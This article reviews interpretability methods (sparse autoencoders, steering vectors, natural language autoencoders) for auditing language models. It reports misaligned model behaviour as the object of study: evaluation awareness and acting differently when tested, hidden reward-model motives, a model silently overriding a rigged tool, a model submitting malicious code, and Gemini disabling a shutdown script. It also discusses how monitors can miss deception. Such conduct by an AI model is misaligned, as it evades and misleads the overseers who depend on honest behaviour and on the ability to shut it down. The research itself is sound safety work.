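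Anthropic's researchers compared SAE features near the start and end of the later stages of training. Some of the features that grew most were for fake or suspicious content. The researchers also built steering vectors without the SAE, by taking the difference between activations on contrasting prompts. Subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to roughly 8%.

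Here the features suggested an explanation, and an intervention tested it. The safety conclusion rests on the intervention, which didn't need an SAE. Nanda (2025) used the case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue that simple steering can work better than more complex methods. The 8% is still hard to interpret. Subtracting the vector may have removed the model's suspicion, but it may also have weakened something else that the contrasting prompts happened to share, such as general caution. The 8% is also not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, since the test scenarios are extreme by design.

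### From a special investigation to a routine score

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was also using features for monitoring. For the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* and the later card for Claude Opus 4.7, researchers chose concepts in advance, including reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, and used contrasting pairs of texts to obtain SAE features for them. They then used the features to filter a sample of transcripts from training.

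False alarms do little harm here, because anyone who reads the transcript can dismiss them. But nobody checks the transcripts that the filter doesn't flag, so the method can't show that deception was rare in training unless somebody has measured the features' recall.

Other figures in the cards are claims about how often a model is in a particular state of mind. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, white-box analysis (analysis of the model's internal activity) indicated that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. The newest card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, reports a similar measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic produced it. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each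 transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview isn't comparable with these figures, because it counts transcripts in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

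The passages that cheema quotes refer to "readouts" without naming SAEs, so the 43% isn't evidence for SAE features in particular. The cards clearly still include white-box analysis, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on it. It is less clear whether that analysis still relies heavily on sparse autoencoders.

cheema's main complaint concerns the fourth link in the chain, whether the model uses the feature. The score's definition requires that awareness shape a substantive choice, yet cheema finds little or no estimate in the card of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A judge that reads a suspicious readout next to a refusal can see that the two fit together. To learn whether the model would have acted differently without the suspicion, somebody has to remove it, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5. On this point, the 2025 evidence was better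 than a higher-volume score.

Changing a prompt can sometimes provide the same kind of evidence as examining features. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. One possible excuse is that the model thought everything in the test was simulated. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate didn't fall. Lindsey cites Anthropic's investigation of this incident as an example of work that depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Features might help show what the model was thinking, but the replay limits the plausible answers whatever the features show.

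### Descriptions instead of features

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 replace the list of active features with a few short paragraphs of text. One of an NLA's two language models, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z, and the other, the reconstructor, works back from z alone. Training makes this error small:

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

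Two untrained copies of a model can't do this, because the verbaliser has never been trained on activations in place of words, so it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read a text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it, then train the verbaliser to produce that list from the activation. After this training, the descriptions typically explain 30–40% of the variance in activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

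An NLA shares several weaknesses with an SAE. Its training rewards good reconstruction whether or not the descriptions are true, and the descriptions leave out 20–40% of the variance. What they mention also depends on the choice of layer. When the team examined a model with a hidden motive to please its reward model (the system that scores answers in training), descriptions from an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models. Descriptions from an NLA two thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned the odd habits that the motive had caused.

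Missing information is as much of a problem for NLA descriptions as low recall is for a feature. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and the NLA detected this suspicion less often than simply reading the transcript did. This was partly because the team sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but the suspicion was missing even from the descriptions of tokens right beside where Claude wrote it.

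NLAs also introduce new problems. An SAE feature's strength is calculated in a fixed way, so the same activation always gives the same number, and any error about the feature's meaning comes from the label. An NLA generates a new description each time, with some randomness, and the description can be fluent but false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA wrote that the text referred to a particular chronicle, which the text never mentions. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible from the activation and describe the inference as if the target model had made it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying possibility, and they accept that SAEs and linear probes presumably have less capacity to invent things.

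They also checked whether the two models were using a private code, passing information through odd word choices that a human reader would miss. They found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly.

Anyone can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself. The team found that general claims about themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description also tended to hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was too inconsistent to test individual claims. All these findings come from claims about the text, and nobody knows whether they hold for claims about what the model believes or intends, which are the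 ones an auditor cares about. A false claim about the model could be repeated across tokens as easily as a true one.

### How Anthropic corroborated its findings

Because of these problems, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLA descriptions to generate hypotheses, then test those hypotheses with other methods. The strength of the resulting evidence depends on the test.

The best case comes from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The descriptions showed the model treating one user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied in Russian. The same happened in transcripts that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and later found such examples.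 They are good evidence because they exist outside the model and the team might not have found any. To show that these examples caused the problem, the team would need to retrain the model without them.

In another case, researchers used SAE features as the second method. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran and outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92.

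The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. That reading is reasonable, but the attribution graph supports only the account of the arithmetic, so the NLA is the only evidence for the claim about the model's intentions, which matters most for safety.

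In a third test, the team edited the NLA's descriptions. They told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked for an odd number in the user message. The model nearly always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description at one token of the prompt, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Steering with the difference between the two reconstructions produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the effect is hard to explain as a simple push towards certain words. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

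Evaluation awareness is harder to corroborate because nobody can observe what a model believes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tests whether the NLA's measurements change as expected. It counts a transcript as aware if the NLA's description of any of 50 random tokens refers to a test. This happened on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The model never voiced suspicion in the destructive-action tests. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven tests, although several of the differences were within the noise.

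The team also steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and the measurements changed accordingly. This is the weakest of the three checks because the steering vector changes the activations that the NLA then reads. The result therefore shows mainly that an NLA can detect an added direction.

The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many tokens are checked in each transcript. If descriptions at different tokens were independent, a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test at each of 50 tokens would mark 26% of transcripts as aware (1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26). With 200 tokens per transcript, the same model would score about 70%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and advise using the measure only to compare one test or condition with another. Some of the signal may also come from the model recognising the format of a benchmark, which is not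 quite the same as suspecting that its behaviour is being examined.

NLAs did have one clear advantage over SAEs. In the auditing game with the hidden motive, Anthropic's automated auditor uncovered the motive in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and no access to the training data, but in fewer than 3% with other tools. The SAE, trained on generic text, had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. An earlier SAE had helped auditors when its training data included documents about that idea. The NLA didn't need those documents in its own training data, but it began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already learned from them.

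NLAs take too much compute to replace SAEs everywhere. They generate about 500 tokens for every activation they describe, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. SAEs and probes need less compute and might still be practical for monitoring a whole training run.

### Why research groups changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE research in March 2025, and that December *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the team's wider change of approach. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, largely trying to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. It now regards this as a tactical mistake, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned far more from tests on practical tasks.

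The team still considers SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person. But it decided they weren't useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them. That decision is mainly about where effort is most useful, though it rests partly on evidence about reliability from the experiment on harmful requests.

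The new approach is to choose a concrete safety problem and try the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. After they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Using an SAE would have taken more work and probably added very little.

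Nanda, who leads the team, has also become more pessimistic about interpretability's original ambition. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. His judgement covers much more than SAEs.

Some readers of the team's post thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that researchers can rarely predict how an important breakthrough will be useful, and that demanding quick results steers people away from such work. The team concedes that this may be true and that its members disagree about it. But it expects the field to do plenty of curiosity-driven research anyway, because many researchers enjoy it.

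Anthropic changed direction later and for somewhat different reasons. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had moved away from a long-term plan to break models into understandable components and explain how those components interact. Most of the team's work is now meant to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are to detect misalignment that models don't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

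AI developers have two reasons to want working interpretability tools sooner. The first is that models' reasoning is becoming harder to read. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The second is that a growing number of incidents need investigating. Neither reason shows that SAE features are unreliable, but they weaken one of DeepMind's arguments. Reading the model's reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2025, but this will work less often if models stop writing their reasoning down.

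Other researchers still think SAEs are worth improving, because many of the known failures have identifiable causes. Bhalla and colleagues attribute failures to designs that ignore curved concepts, Song and colleagues to poorly chosen settings, and Peng and colleagues to dictionaries that are too small. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme also describe SAEs as a valuable tool. They present a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes from June.

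These researchers and DeepMind's team disagree less than it seems, because a probe or steering vector could outperform even a much better SAE when the auditor already knows what to look for. NLAs are now an alternative to SAEs for auditors who don't.
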